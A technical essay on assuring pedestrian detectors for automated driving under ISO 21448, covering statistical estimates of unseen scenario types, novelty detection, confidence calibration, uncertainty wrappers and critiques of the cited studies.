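ISO 21448 expects developers to deal with situations that nobody has listed. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains that the standard classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The likelihood of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario must be sufficiently small. The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk. Two statistical estimates are simple enough for any team to try.

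The first is the 3/N rule (with N for the number of samples), used earlier for missed detections. If an event has probability p, the chance that N independent samples do not contain it is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Suppose the team has thought of people on stilts and finds none in 6,000 encounters. It can then say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one encounter in 2,000 involves stilts.

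This bound applies to a single kind of event that someone has named. There could be a hundred kinds that nobody has named, and together they could be much more common than one in 2,000. The Good–Turing estimate deals with all of them at once:

probability of an unseen type ≈ f₁ / n

where n is the number of samples and f₁ is the number of types that occur exactly once. If 12 types of scenario occur once in 6,000 samples, about 0.2 percent of encounters are of types that the data do not contain.

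Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, explains the estimate of unseen types as a form of leave-one-out testing. The test leaves out each of the 6,000 encounters in turn and checks whether its type still occurs among the other 5,999. The type is missing only if it occurred once, which is true of 12 encounters. The probability that the next encounter is of a new type should therefore be about 12 in 6,000.

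The estimate is rough because it rests on only 12 such types. If their number follows a Poisson distribution, the 95 percent range is about 0.1 to 0.35 percent (own arithmetic), and the true uncertainty may be larger. The estimate also doesn't identify the unseen types or measure how dangerous they are.

Unseen types of people can account for most dangerous misses even if they make up only 0.2 percent of encounters. Suppose a detector dangerously misses one in 10,000 people of familiar types and one in ten of unseen types. The unseen types then account for two thirds of all dangerous misses.

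### When the estimates are wrong

Both estimates assume that the samples are independent and come from the same streets, seasons and times of day as the vehicle's later encounters. Targeted collection breaks this assumption. If the team stages 300 encounters with wheelchair users to fill a gap, those recordings belong in the coverage count but not in either estimate, since both need a random sample of ordinary driving.

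Repeated samples make the result look too good. If a car passes the same unicyclist every morning for a week, that type occurs seven times and no longer counts toward f₁. If an engineer counts frames instead of encounters, hardly any type occurs exactly once, and the estimate falls almost to zero.

The result also depends on how finely the team divides its types. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show this with wristband sensors that recognize activities such as walking. They define blind-spot mass as the total probability of all states with fewer than τ samples:

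Bₙ(τ) = Σ P(x) over all states x with Nₙ(x) < τ

Here Nₙ(x) is the number of samples of state x. In a public dataset, adding the sensor's tilt to the activity raised the number of distinct states from 14 to 44, and adding the intensity of movement raised it to 78. The blind-spot mass rose as well. With a still finer division, about 95 percent of the probability lay in states with fewer than five samples. They also found about 95 percent in the records of 275 hospital admissions, and take the agreement as evidence that the method is general. But splitting states further can push the figure towards 100 percent, and 275 admissions spread over many diagnoses were bound to leave most diagnoses with few samples.

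A team that wants to copy the method should also check the calculation. The abstract describes a Good–Turing calculation, but for the reported results Pal and colleagues estimate each state's probability as its share of the sample, which gives every unseen state a probability of zero. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls this the simple estimator's "missing probability mass". The Good–Turing estimate is just as easy to compute. It is the number of samples whose state occurs at most τ times, divided by n, which for τ = 1 is again f₁/n.

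A frozen list is a stronger check than either estimate on old data. The team closes its list of types, records N new encounters at random, and counts how many don't fit. Because "not on the list" is a single event defined in advance, the 3/N rule covers all unlisted types together. If 6,000 new encounters all fit, fewer than 0.05 percent of encounters are likely to be of an unlisted type. If some don't fit, the usual binomial limit applies. The check works only if whoever sorts the encounters is willing to say that one doesn't fit, since unlisted types could otherwise be put under a vague type such as "other person".

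### Driving studies of completeness

Driving researchers seem to have used the first estimate more than Good–Turing. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, treat completeness as a coupon collector's problem, like working out how many packets of football stickers it takes to fill an album. They add a hypothetical undiscovered scenario type with a chosen probability, then simulate random draws until every type has appeared.

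A hypothetical type with probability 0.001 requires 2,991 samples at 95 percent confidence, almost exactly the 3,000 given by the 3/N rule. The simulation result differs noticeably from the rule only if some known types are rarer than the hypothetical one. In a made-up city distribution with type probabilities as low as 0.0001, the requirement rises to 46,007 samples. Three of the four distributions are fictional and the fourth has only six types, so the results illustrate the method but provide little information about real traffic.

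For a probability of 0.00001, two of the distributions give about 333,000 samples and the other two about 300,000. All four should give roughly 300,000, since the hypothetical type is by far the rarest in each. A probability of 0.000009 would produce the higher values, so a rounding error seems likely.

*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier et al., 2025) applied the method to drone footage of traffic on German highways. A neural network sorted 9,841 training scenarios into categories, and the researchers varied the number of categories.

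| Categories | Samples needed for a new type with probability 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 |
| 128 | 29,986 |
| 253 | 35,773 |

By this criterion, the same 9,841 scenarios are more than enough for 64 categories but less than a third of the number needed for 128, although Hauer and colleagues had concluded that the number of types hardly matters. The requirement probably jumps because finer categories contain fewer scenarios. A requirement of about 30,000 samples is consistent with a rarest category whose probability is about 0.0001, or one scenario out of 9,841. At least one of the 128 categories therefore probably contained a single scenario, and Good–Turing estimation is based on the number of such categories.

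Roßberg and colleagues call their figures approximations because they ran 100,000 simulations, while their formula required trillions. The shortfall is probably harmless, because Hauer and colleagues allow an error of 1 percent of the mean, which requires about 38,000 simulations for the rarest type (own arithmetic). A bigger problem is that the researchers balanced the dataset so that staying in lane, changing to the left and changing to the right were about equally common. Both completeness methods depend on the category frequencies, which therefore differ from those on the highway.

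A third approach estimates coverage by extrapolating a growth curve. *Acquire Driving Scenarios Efficiently* (2023) measures how the covered range of values grows as scenarios accumulate, fits a function to that growth, and estimates that a driving dataset covers 81.52 percent of the real variation. The two decimal places are misleading because the fitted curve overestimates coverage if single scenarios cover a large part of the range. The estimate also describes each scenario only by road users' entry and exit speeds, so it does not measure coverage of lighting, clothing or pedestrians whose legs are hidden.

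The frozen list seems the most useful of these methods for a perception team. It requires no assumption about the probability of an undiscovered type, and the team can review the recordings of encounters that don't fit the list.

### Recognizing the edge of the ODD while driving

After release, the car has to detect when it leaves the conditions that the data represent. For the first three attributes in the table, ordinary sensors and a map are enough. The car can calculate the height of the sun from the time and the car's own position, measure rain with a rain sensor and find tunnels on the map. Such checks are easy to test, so it makes sense to write the ODD limits in terms of things the car can measure, such as "sun at least 5 degrees above the horizon" instead of "daytime".

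Inputs that are unusual in some way nobody listed need a different method. Czarnecki and Salay's 2018 proposal was novelty detection with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a much smaller set of numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from them. Engineers train it on the training images without using the labels. It learns to rebuild images like those and should do worse with others, so the difference between input and reconstruction serves as a novelty score:

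score(x) = ‖x − reconstruction(x)‖²

If the score exceeds a threshold, the system flags the input as out-of-distribution. The team can set the threshold using images from ordinary drives that it kept out of training, for example at the 99th percentile of their scores.

The method has two weaknesses for finding pedestrians. First, an autoencoder can reconstruct a smooth, simple object well even if the training data contained none like it, yet may fail on finely textured things, such as leaves, that the data did contain. Second, the score is an average over the whole image. A person 40 pixels high and 16 wide fills 0.03 percent of a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel image, so the score hardly changes even if the reconstruction of that person fails completely.

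Later methods mostly score the internal values of a trained classifier or detector. Pal and colleagues list three common ones. The simplest uses the highest class probability that the model outputs, which is really a confidence estimate. Energy scores combine the model's raw outputs for all classes. The third method takes the features that the network has computed for an object and measures their distance from the typical features of each class:

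d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

where f is the list of features, μ is the class average and Σ describes how the features usually vary together. An unusual object can then receive a high score even if it is small, because the calculation concerns the object and not the image. It fails if the detector proposes no object there at all.

Another approach describes the whole scene in words. *Towards Explainable, Safe Autonomous Driving with Language Embeddings for Novelty Identification* (2024) uses models that connect images with language to convert each scene into a list of numbers, groups similar scenes, and treats those outside the groups as novel. It then describes in text how a novel scene differs from the others. Engineers can use a description such as "people carrying a large mirror across the road" to decide what data to collect next, which they could not do from a numerical distance alone.

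*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) also defines corner cases by the distribution of the data rather than by a hand-written list of unusual scenarios. Its tests include Lost & Found, a dataset of small objects on the road, with artificial fog added. The added fog allows the tests to combine two unusual conditions, which a benchmark with one anomaly per image cannot do. As with other simulated weather, success in artificial fog is weak evidence of success in real fog.

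### What the error rates mean on the road

Benchmarks for novelty detection commonly report the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95 percent of the unusual inputs. Some count pixels, so a false-alarm rate of 1 percent means about 20,000 wrongly flagged pixels in a single image. Others count images or objects, so a team needs to check the unit before comparing results.

A novelty detector that does well in a benchmark can still be useless in traffic, because unusual encounters are rare. Suppose 0.2 percent of encounters are of unseen types, and the detector catches 95 percent of these and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the others. In 10,000 encounters, it flags 19 of the 20 unusual ones and 499 ordinary ones, so fewer than 4 percent of its alarms are correct. If the car braked hard at each alarm, it would brake for no reason about once in 20 encounters.

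Czarnecki and Salay suggest using the frequency of novel inputs as a measure of F7. With these error rates, the detector would flag 5.2 percent of encounters, 26 times the true share. Subtracting the known false alarms gives the right answer only if their rate stays constant:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If autumn leaves raised the false-alarm rate from 5 to 6 percent without anyone noticing, the estimated share of unusual inputs would rise from 0.2 to 1.3 percent. The flag rate is more useful for comparisons over time. The team can investigate a sudden rise on one street or in one vehicle without knowing the exact share of unusual inputs.

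Pal and colleagues point out that many benchmarks use specially selected datasets of outliers, while a common failure in industry involves valid but rare situations within the intended domain. For example, a detector that recognizes a sofa on the road as unusual may not react to a wheelchair user.

### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

A novelty detector estimates whether an input is unfamiliar, but the planner depends on whether the perception output is correct. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that rare cases are not always difficult, even if they were missing during development, and that some cases, such as a strongly occluded pedestrian, are inherently hard. Rare and common cases can each be easy or difficult.

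| | Detector finds the person | Detector misses the person |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | An adult on a crosswalk at noon | An adult in a dark coat in front of a dark van |
| Unusual input | A person in a carnival costume with visible arms and legs | A person crawling after a dropped phone |

The person in the dark coat is the most serious problem for novelty detection. Parked vans and dark coats are common, so nothing in the input would trigger an alarm. The carnival costume triggers an alarm, as the detector's designers intended, but for planning purposes it is a false alarm.

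Suppose the pedestrian detector misses 100 people in 10,000 encounters, and the novelty detector flags 200 encounters, including 20 of the misses. A flagged encounter is then about 12 times as likely to contain a miss as an unflagged one, which makes the flag a good way to choose recordings for labeling. But the pedestrian detector was right in 180 of the 200 flagged encounters, and the novelty detector did not flag 80 of the 100 misses, so the flag is too unreliable for a safety case to depend on it to catch misses.

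Testers should therefore report both the share of unusual inputs and the share of misperceptions that the novelty detector flags. Only the second rate matters for the claim that the car stops in time. Estimating the model's confidence in each output is a different method with its own weaknesses.

Flags can also be used to request remote assistance. Koopman calls it the "unlikely hero" of edge cases but wants the industry to get serious about how effective it is. A remote operator can help when a car has stopped in front of something strange, but not when it has overlooked a person, because then the car doesn't request help.

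### New cameras and new places

F7 also covers changes in the sensors. A garage may replace the windscreen, a supplier may change the lens coating, or an update may alter how the camera processes colour. None of these changes affects the ODD, yet each can make all earlier recordings slightly unrepresentative. Novelty detection is a poor safeguard against sensor changes because the image from a camera that has turned by one degree looks ordinary.

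A direct check takes little effort. If the car parks every night in front of a printed board 10 m away, a one-degree rotation of the running example's camera moves the board by 29 pixels in the image, so software could easily notice a tenth of a degree. For a new camera model, the team can mount the old and new cameras side by side for a few weeks and compare the detections person by person. It should also store the camera version with every encounter, so that it can see from the coverage counts which combinations it has recorded only with the old camera.

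The types of encounter and their frequencies vary from place to place. Hauer and colleagues note that many European city centres separate cars from bicycles, while traffic in Indian city centres is mostly mixed. They add that more data from the flatlands are unlikely to reveal scenarios that occur in the mountains. A completeness estimate is therefore valid only for the area where the team collected the sample.

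Before opening a second city, the team can repeat the frozen-list test there in shadow mode. If 3,000 random encounters all fit the list, unlisted types account for less than 0.1 percent of encounters in that city. The team should also compare how often each type occurs in the two cities, because a change in frequency can raise the rate of dangerous misses even if no type is new. Suppose the detector dangerously misses one wheelchair user in 100 and one other person in 10,000. If wheelchair users make up 0.2 percent of pedestrians in the first city and 2 percent on a route past a hospital in the second, the overall rate of dangerous misses is about 2.5 times as high on that route (own arithmetic).

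### Bringing field data back into development

Czarnecki and Salay consider extensive validation testing and field data collection necessary for finding unknown unknowns. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) argues that some events, such as an emergency reaction or an unexpected takeover by the driver, can be observed only in customers' vehicles, not in test drives. It also proposes using fleet data to check whether triggering conditions are more common in some scenarios than in others, such as rain in scenarios with slippery roads.

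A vehicle can't upload everything, so engineers define triggers that save a recording. Hard braking and takeovers are obvious triggers, but they miss cases where the system overlooked a pedestrian who stepped back in time. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* describes running two different autopilots in one vehicle and saving the moments when they disagree. Late detections are also good triggers. If a person first appears in the detector's output at 12 m, the software can search the earlier images for the same person and check whether anything was hiding them.

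Triggers record difficult situations more often than ordinary ones, so triggered recordings cannot be used to estimate how common any situation is. The fleet should also save short recordings at random times, and the Good–Turing estimate and the frozen-list test should use only these random recordings.

Experts still have to examine unusual recordings to identify new conditions that affect perception. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) starts from a Bayesian network of the conditions that engineers already know to affect a lidar. Statistical tests flag scenes that fit the network poorly, experts look for a new condition in them, and the engineers add it to the network and test again. At a significance level of 5 percent, the tests would flag about 500 of 10,000 scenes by chance alone, so the experts' time is likely to be the bottleneck.

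A situation missing from the data can be an ordinary one. In May 2025, Waymo reported a recall to NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, covering 1,212 robotaxis whose software could let them hit chains, gates and similar barriers. Chains across driveways are common in cities, but a list built around road users has no obvious row for them, and the images show little of them. In the running example's camera, a chain 2 cm thick is about one pixel high at 28 m, the distance at which the car has to react.

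If a team found such a case in its own fleet, it would again use the written ODD to decide between F2 and F7. For an F2 gap, the team has to add the attribute, record examples and repeat the affected tests. If the ODD excludes streets with chains and the car drove there anyway, the fault lies in how the car recognizes the limits of its ODD. Either way, other attributes are worth rechecking, because a team that overlooked chains may also have overlooked ropes and barrier tape.

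### Two gap entries

The figures below are invented, except for those calculated above. In the frozen-list test, five of 3,000 new encounters (0.17 percent) did not fit the list. The upper limit on this rate is 0.35 percent at 95 percent confidence. The result agrees with the Good–Turing estimate of 0.2 percent.

| Field | Development coverage | Operational domain |
|---|---|---|
| Source | F2: rare kinds of pedestrian in combination with occlusion and low sun | F7: a second city, and replacement cameras from a new supplier |
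| Claim affected | The measured miss rate applies to all pedestrians within the ODD | The evidence from development applies to the streets and cameras in service |
| Mitigation | Staged recordings for 31 empty value pairs, and removal of tunnels from the ODD | Limits that the car checks by map, clock and rain sensor, a nightly camera check against a board, and recordings triggered by novelty flags and late detections |
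| Measurement | Encounters per value pair, the Good–Turing estimate from 6,000 random encounters, and a frozen-list test with 3,000 more | Novelty flags per 1,000 encounters for each city and camera version, and monthly labeling of random recordings |
| Remainder | Most combinations of three values have no recordings. About 0.2 percent of encounters are of unlisted types | People whom the detector misses in ordinary-looking images, which raise no flag |
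| Restriction on use | No operation in tunnels. The lower speed beside parked vehicles stays in force | Only streets in areas that have passed a frozen-list test. A car that fails the camera check stays in the depot |
| What would reopen it | An encounter that does not fit the list, or a new version of the pedestrian definition | A flag rate twice the usual level on any street, a new camera, windscreen or image-processing update, or a planned extension of the area |

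## Finding and limiting the weaknesses of the trained model

Even with a clear definition, correct labels and recordings that match real driving conditions, a trained detector misses some people in ordinary-looking images. Czarnecki and Salay use the term "model uncertainty" (F6) for doubt about what a model has learned and how it will decide. This uncertainty depends on the model class, the model's capacity (roughly, how complicated a rule it can represent), the training data and the training procedure.

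Kläs summarizes how statisticians split a model's error on new data into three parts. Bias comes from a model being too simple for the task, variance comes from the particular examples it learned from, and irreducible error would remain with any model. More training data reduces variance. Making the model more complex, for example by enlarging the network, reduces bias but can increase variance.

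### Telling model errors from the others

Training also depends on chance. A random number generator sets the network's starting values and the order of the images, and engineers can change both by changing the generator's starting number, called the seed. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) explains that different runs generally converge to different solutions, and that the resulting models can disagree about the same test image.

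Average scores don't show whether two training runs miss the same people. *Order Matters* (2026) reports average-precision scores of about 49 to 53 for four detectors trained with three seeds each, with standard deviations across seeds of only 0.06 to 0.15 points. But suppose two runs each miss 500 of 10,000 pedestrians, and only 300 of them are the same people. Both miss rates are 5 percent, yet each run finds 200 people whom the other misses. The team therefore has to compare the runs person by person.

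| Test | Points to the model | Points elsewhere | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain with other seeds | Only some runs miss the person | Every run misses the person | All runs share an architecture, so the model may still be at fault |
| Add recordings of similar people | The misses remain | The misses disappear (F2) | The new recordings may also have better labels |
| Change the architecture and keep the data | The misses disappear | The misses remain | The new network may also use larger images |
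| Examine groups of misses | Labels and images are sound, and examples are plentiful | People are barely visible or wrongly labeled (F1, F3, F5) | Some groups stand out by chance |

Examining errors by group takes the least computing, so it makes sense to do it first. Suppose people pushing bicycles account for 2 percent of encounters but 15 percent of dangerous misses, even though the labels are correct and the training data contain thousands of such people. The network may treat any bicycle as a sign of a rider. To check, the team can film the same person crossing with and without the bicycle. It should also confirm any pattern on new recordings, in case the group stood out by chance.

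When a team trains several versions of a model, the one with the best score may just have suited the test images. *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) scanned up to 10,000 random seeds on small images and found that the spread was modest, but unusually good and bad runs were easy to find. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) split its test data in two and found that the quarter of runs that did best on one part beat the average on the other by only 0.02 percentage points. A team that picks the version with the best test score therefore needs a fresh test set to measure that version's miss rate.

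### How a detector estimates its confidence

Most detectors attach a score between 0 and 1 to each box. The score helps rank the boxes, but a score of 0.9 does not guarantee that nine out of ten such boxes are right. Engineers have three main ways to better estimate, on the road, how likely a box is to be right.

The first uses dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units. Engineers often use it in training, but they can also leave it on in the vehicle and run each image through the network several times. Gautam, Gheraibia and colleagues (2021), in *Runtime Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Autonomous Vehicles*, did this with a traffic-sign classifier. They averaged the class probabilities over the passes and calculated the entropy of the average:

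H = −Σ p̄ₖ log₂ p̄ₖ

where p̄ₖ is the average probability of class k. Suppose five passes give "pedestrian" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.15 and 0.10. The average is 0.59 and the entropy is 0.98, almost the maximum of 1 for two classes, although a single pass could have given 0.95. Gautam and colleagues added an estimate of the noise in the image and converted the sum into a probability that the classification was correct. That probability then fed into a driving decision. In their case study of two vehicles driving in convoy, the follower switches to ordinary adaptive cruise control if it cannot verify the speed limit or the safe distance.

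The second method is an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately, usually from different seeds. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) used four lidar networks to detect cars and measured uncertainty in two ways. The first measure rises as the networks' boxes overlap less. The second is 1 minus the average confidence, where a network that outputs no box counts as zero. If three networks output confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and the fourth outputs no box, the uncertainty is 1 − 2.4/4 = 0.4.

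Single-pass methods train one network to estimate the size of its own error. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, trained theirs to minimize

(x̂ − x)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

where x̂ is the estimated position, x the labeled position and σ² the predicted variance. A large variance shrinks the first term but increases the second, so the sum is lowest when σ² equals the squared error.

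The main advantage of a single pass is speed. According to *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), the drawbacks of ensembles and dropout include changes to the model and its training, and dropout methods also run more slowly. If one pass takes 25 ms, six in succession take 150 ms, which is too slow for a camera that delivers an image every 100 ms.

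All three methods have trouble when the detector proposes no box for a person, because there is no detection to assign a confidence to. Patel and Jung's ensemble kept a detection only if at least three networks contributed a box. After this vote, its detections matched 86 percent of the labeled cars in KITTI but only 40 percent in nuScenes, where the count included distant and hidden cars. The uncertainty measures provide no information about the unmatched cars.

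### What calibration means

A detector is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. To check this, engineers sort detections into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ w_b · |s_b − π_b|

Here w_b is the share of detections in bin b, s_b their average confidence and π_b the share of them that are correct. Suppose 1,000 boxes have a confidence of 0.9 and 800 of them are correct, while another 1,000 have a confidence of 0.6 and 550 are correct. The calibration error is then 0.5 · 0.10 + 0.5 · 0.05 = 7.5 percent.

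A detector can have a low calibration error even if its confidence scores do not distinguish correct boxes from incorrect ones. For example, if 95 percent of its boxes are correct, giving every box a confidence of 0.95 makes it perfectly calibrated. Calibration error also does not reflect missed pedestrians, since it covers only boxes that the detector reported.

To recalibrate a frozen detector, engineers run it on labeled recordings outside the training set and fit a curve from its raw scores to the observed share of correct boxes. In the example, the curve would map a score of 0.9 to 0.8. Beemelmanns and colleagues compared this method with dropout and ensembles on nuScenes. The table shows the average calibration error over ten object classes and the mean average precision (mAP).

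| Method | Camera: calibration error | Camera: mAP | Lidar: calibration error | Camera, corrupted images: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8.6% | 38.3 | 15.5% | 13.0% |
| Dropout, six passes | 9.5% | 36.9 | 16.5% | – |
| Ensemble of six | 9.1% | 33.2 | 16.0% | – |
| One curve for all classes | 7.5% | 38.3 | 9.9% | 12.0% |
| One curve per class | 3.0% | 38.3 | 1.9% | 7.4% |
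| One curve per class, with familiarity | 3.0% | 38.4 | 1.8% | 7.2% |

The last row is the paper's own method, which also measures how closely the network's internal values for an object resemble those of correct detections in training. This idea comes from novelty detection.

Of the methods that gave a large improvement, fitting one curve per class needed the least computing. Dropout and the ensemble needed several times as much computing and did slightly worse than no correction. Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute their poor results to the step that merges boxes from different passes or networks, which tended to combine neighbouring objects. The result therefore partly reflects the merging rule, but a pedestrian detector would face the same problem with a group on a crosswalk.

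On corrupted data, standard recalibration with a separate curve for each class still removed 43 percent of the error. Their paper describes standard recalibration as hardly better than none, but that is true only of the single curve. Taking familiarity into account helped more when the detector moved to another city. It reduced the camera detector's calibration error from 5.1 to 3.6 percent when the detector was trained and calibrated in Boston and tested in Singapore.

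Ensembles do not always perform worse than dropout. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), a study of simulated bumper impacts, an ensemble had a lower average error (2.9 percent, against 4.5 percent for dropout), but it was overconfident and dropout was not. A team should compare the methods on its own task.

Changes in weather and lighting can worsen a detector's calibration. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) reports a detector whose calibration error rose from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night. Even in clear weather, its confidence was nearly useless as a probability. Small YOLO detectors, which find and classify objects in one step, stayed better calibrated in the same study.

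### Setting doubtful decisions aside

Suppose the pedestrian detector makes 50,000 decisions about whether part of an image contains a pedestrian, and 1,000 are wrong. A decision that no pedestrian is present can also have a confidence score, even when the detector has missed someone. The engineers set aside the 5 percent of decisions with the lowest confidence.

| | Decisions | Errors | Error rate |
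|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | 1,000 | 2.0% |
| Set aside | 2,500 | 700 | 28% |
| Accepted | 47,500 | 300 | 0.63% |

The car has to respond safely to the 2,500 doubtful decisions, such as by slowing down as if each involved a pedestrian. Since 1,800 of them were right, it will often be more cautious than necessary. Deleting doubtful detections would reduce false alarms but would also leave real people out of the planner's input.

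The 300 confident errors are the remaining problem, because the planner treats them like correct decisions. As with the stopped car, 300 isolated misses would be much less dangerous than missing 25 people in 12 successive frames each.

The confidence threshold should reflect the cost of each kind of error. In the rule used by Taylor (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, missing an object is as bad as λ false alarms. Dropping a box that has probability p of being real then costs λp on average, and keeping it costs 1 − p, so the detector should keep the box if

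p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

With λ = 99, it keeps every box with at least a 1 percent chance of being real. This can cause many false alarms. When Taylor set thresholds that limited misses to 20 percent in each kind of weather, the detectors raised between 1.6 and 117 false alarms per image. With a single threshold for all weather, misses exceeded the limit in fog. Even a 20 percent miss rate would be far too high for the running example if the misses came in long runs.

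Patel and Jung tested whether a threshold chosen in one condition still works in another. A threshold that kept the average share of false detections per frame at 9 percent in clear weather resulted in 17 percent in rain. A standard measure of how well uncertainty separates correct from incorrect detections improved slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856, so it would not have revealed the problem. Transferred thresholds that met a stricter limit of 1 percent accepted at most 29 percent of the correct detections.

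These results treat frames as independent, although they are not. If whole recordings are counted instead, a limit of 1 percent requires at least 299 recordings without a false detection to choose a threshold and 368 to test it. The nuScenes validation data contained only 9 to 12 rainy recordings for each step. Patel and Jung therefore could not determine from these data whether the 1 percent limit held at the level of recordings for any transfer.

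### The uncertainty wrapper

Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, estimate uncertainty without changing the model. Their uncertainty wrapper treats it as a closed box and looks at the circumstances in which it has to work. In the version that Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, build on, the engineers proceed in four steps:

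1. They choose quality factors that the vehicle can measure, such as rain, darkness, motion blur and a dirty lens.
2. They train a decision tree that uses these factors to divide labeled examples into groups with similar error rates.
3. They count the errors in each group on separate calibration data and calculate an upper limit on the group's error rate.
4. On the road, the wrapper finds the group for the current image and outputs that limit. A second part checks whether the vehicle is within the intended scope, for example by its GPS position.

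Groß and colleagues required at least 200 calibration samples per group and 99.9 percent confidence. A group with no errors in 200 independent samples would have an upper limit of 3.4 percent on its error rate (own calculation), so the estimate for a small group is cautious even if the model made no mistakes in it.

The wrapper was tested on images of German traffic signs with artificial rain, darkness, dirt and other defects. The classifier was wrong on 7.9 percent of the images. A majority vote over successive images of the same sign reduced this to 5.6 percent on average, and to 3.7 percent by the tenth image. An extended wrapper, which also used the consistency of earlier classifications, could guarantee an error rate of at most 0.72 percent in 65.9 percent of cases. Multiplying the uncertainties of successive images had the same weakness as the stopped-car calculation. It gave badly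 overconfident results because a dirty lens or fog causes the same mistake repeatedly.

The guaranteed limit of 0.72 percent deserves some caution because the researchers must have counted several images of the same sign as separate evidence. The calibration images came from only 392 series, which the researchers copied 28 times with different artificial conditions. Even 392 independent samples without an error could not support a limit below 1.7 percent (own arithmetic).

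Wrappers have two practical advantages for the pedestrian detector: a safety reviewer can read the decision tree, and the uncertainty estimate doesn't require the detector to output a box. If the team defines the failure as "misses a pedestrian within 28 m", the wrapper can report high uncertainty on a dark, wet street even when the detector finds nothing. But the wrapper can't single out a difficult image if its factors don't cover what makes the image difficult. For example, an image of a person in a dark coat in front of a dark van on a dry, bright day falls into one of the groups with the lowest uncertainty.

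*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) cites an earlier comparison of wrappers with ensembles that found wrappers especially useful when training data were limited. Much of this evidence comes from Fraunhofer IESE, which developed the method. According to its *DIN SPEC 92005*, the institute also provided the deputy chairman for the German specification that uses wrappers as an example, so that example is not an independent endorsement.

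### Does an agent drive better when it knows the uncertainty?

Researchers often justify uncertainty estimates by their value for safety. Aravantinos and Schlicht, in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, point out that few explain the connection. Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, tested one part of this connection in the driving simulator CARLA.

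The researchers trained three agents, programs that learn by trial and error from rewards, to drive 150 m straight ahead behind two vehicles that kept braking. The agents could only accelerate or brake, and they received a coarse overhead map of the road. To simulate misperceptions, the researchers removed one or more vehicles from the map. They trained the first agent with a correct map, the second with a faulty map and no warning, and the third with a faulty map and a signal that identified the missing vehicles. In the main test, the fault changed at random during each of 60 drives.

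| Main test | Faulty map, no signal | Faulty map, with signal |
|---|---|---|
| Drives completed | 58% | 33% |
| Average length of a drive | 3,818 steps | 2,516 steps |
| Average distance travelled | 133 m | 116 m |
| Average gap to the vehicle in front | 38 m | 29 m |
| Share of actions that were braking | 70% | 57% |

The agent trained with a correct map completed none of these drives. The uninformed agent became defensive everywhere. The informed agent closed the gap when the signal showed a correct map and widened it when a vehicle ahead was missing from the map. Grabowsky and colleagues conclude that the informed agent generally completes its task faster while accounting for risks.

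The completion rates don't support that conclusion. The informed agent finished less often in the main test and in all four test conditions. Its drives were shorter partly because more of them ended early, although it also covered about a third more distance per step (own arithmetic). The difference of 25 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance over 60 drives, but the paper appears to compare only one selected agent of each kind, so a different seed could change the result.

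The reward may also have encouraged the agent to take risks. Under the published formula, the penalty for a failed drive equalled the reward for 10 to 17 m of progress, though a failed agent also missed the bonus for finishing. A heavier penalty might have made the agent more careful.

The study's biggest limit is that the signal was never wrong or missing and identified exactly which vehicles the agent could not see. A real confidence estimate would raise false alarms and miss errors that the perception model makes with high confidence. The study therefore shows that an agent can learn to respond to such a signal, but provides no evidence that a real one makes driving safer. A team that adds confidence to the planner's input has to test the whole vehicle again.

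A less ambitious use of the uncertainty is to pass it to the tracker. *UTrack* (2024) reports that this noticeably improves tracking with simple trackers that run in real time.

### Comparing the mitigations

| Mitigation | When it helps most | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted data | The detector fails on a recognizable group with few examples | The misses have no common feature, or the network learns the new recordings' backgrounds |
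| Retraining with other settings or another architecture | Errors vary between runs or disappear with another network | It fixes old misses and creates new ones elsewhere |
| Diverse models | The models miss different people | Shared data or shared starting networks lead to the same misses |
| Cautious driving | The car can recognize the doubtful situation, or slows down regardless of confidence | Confident errors trigger no caution, and frequent false alarms make the car impractical |

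A retrained model needs to be checked for new errors because the total number of missed people can hide them. If the new version detects 120 people whom the old one missed but misses 40 whom the old one detected, the total falls by 80, even though those 40 might all be children. Testing the new version on a fixed set of encounters that earlier versions handled correctly can reveal such losses.

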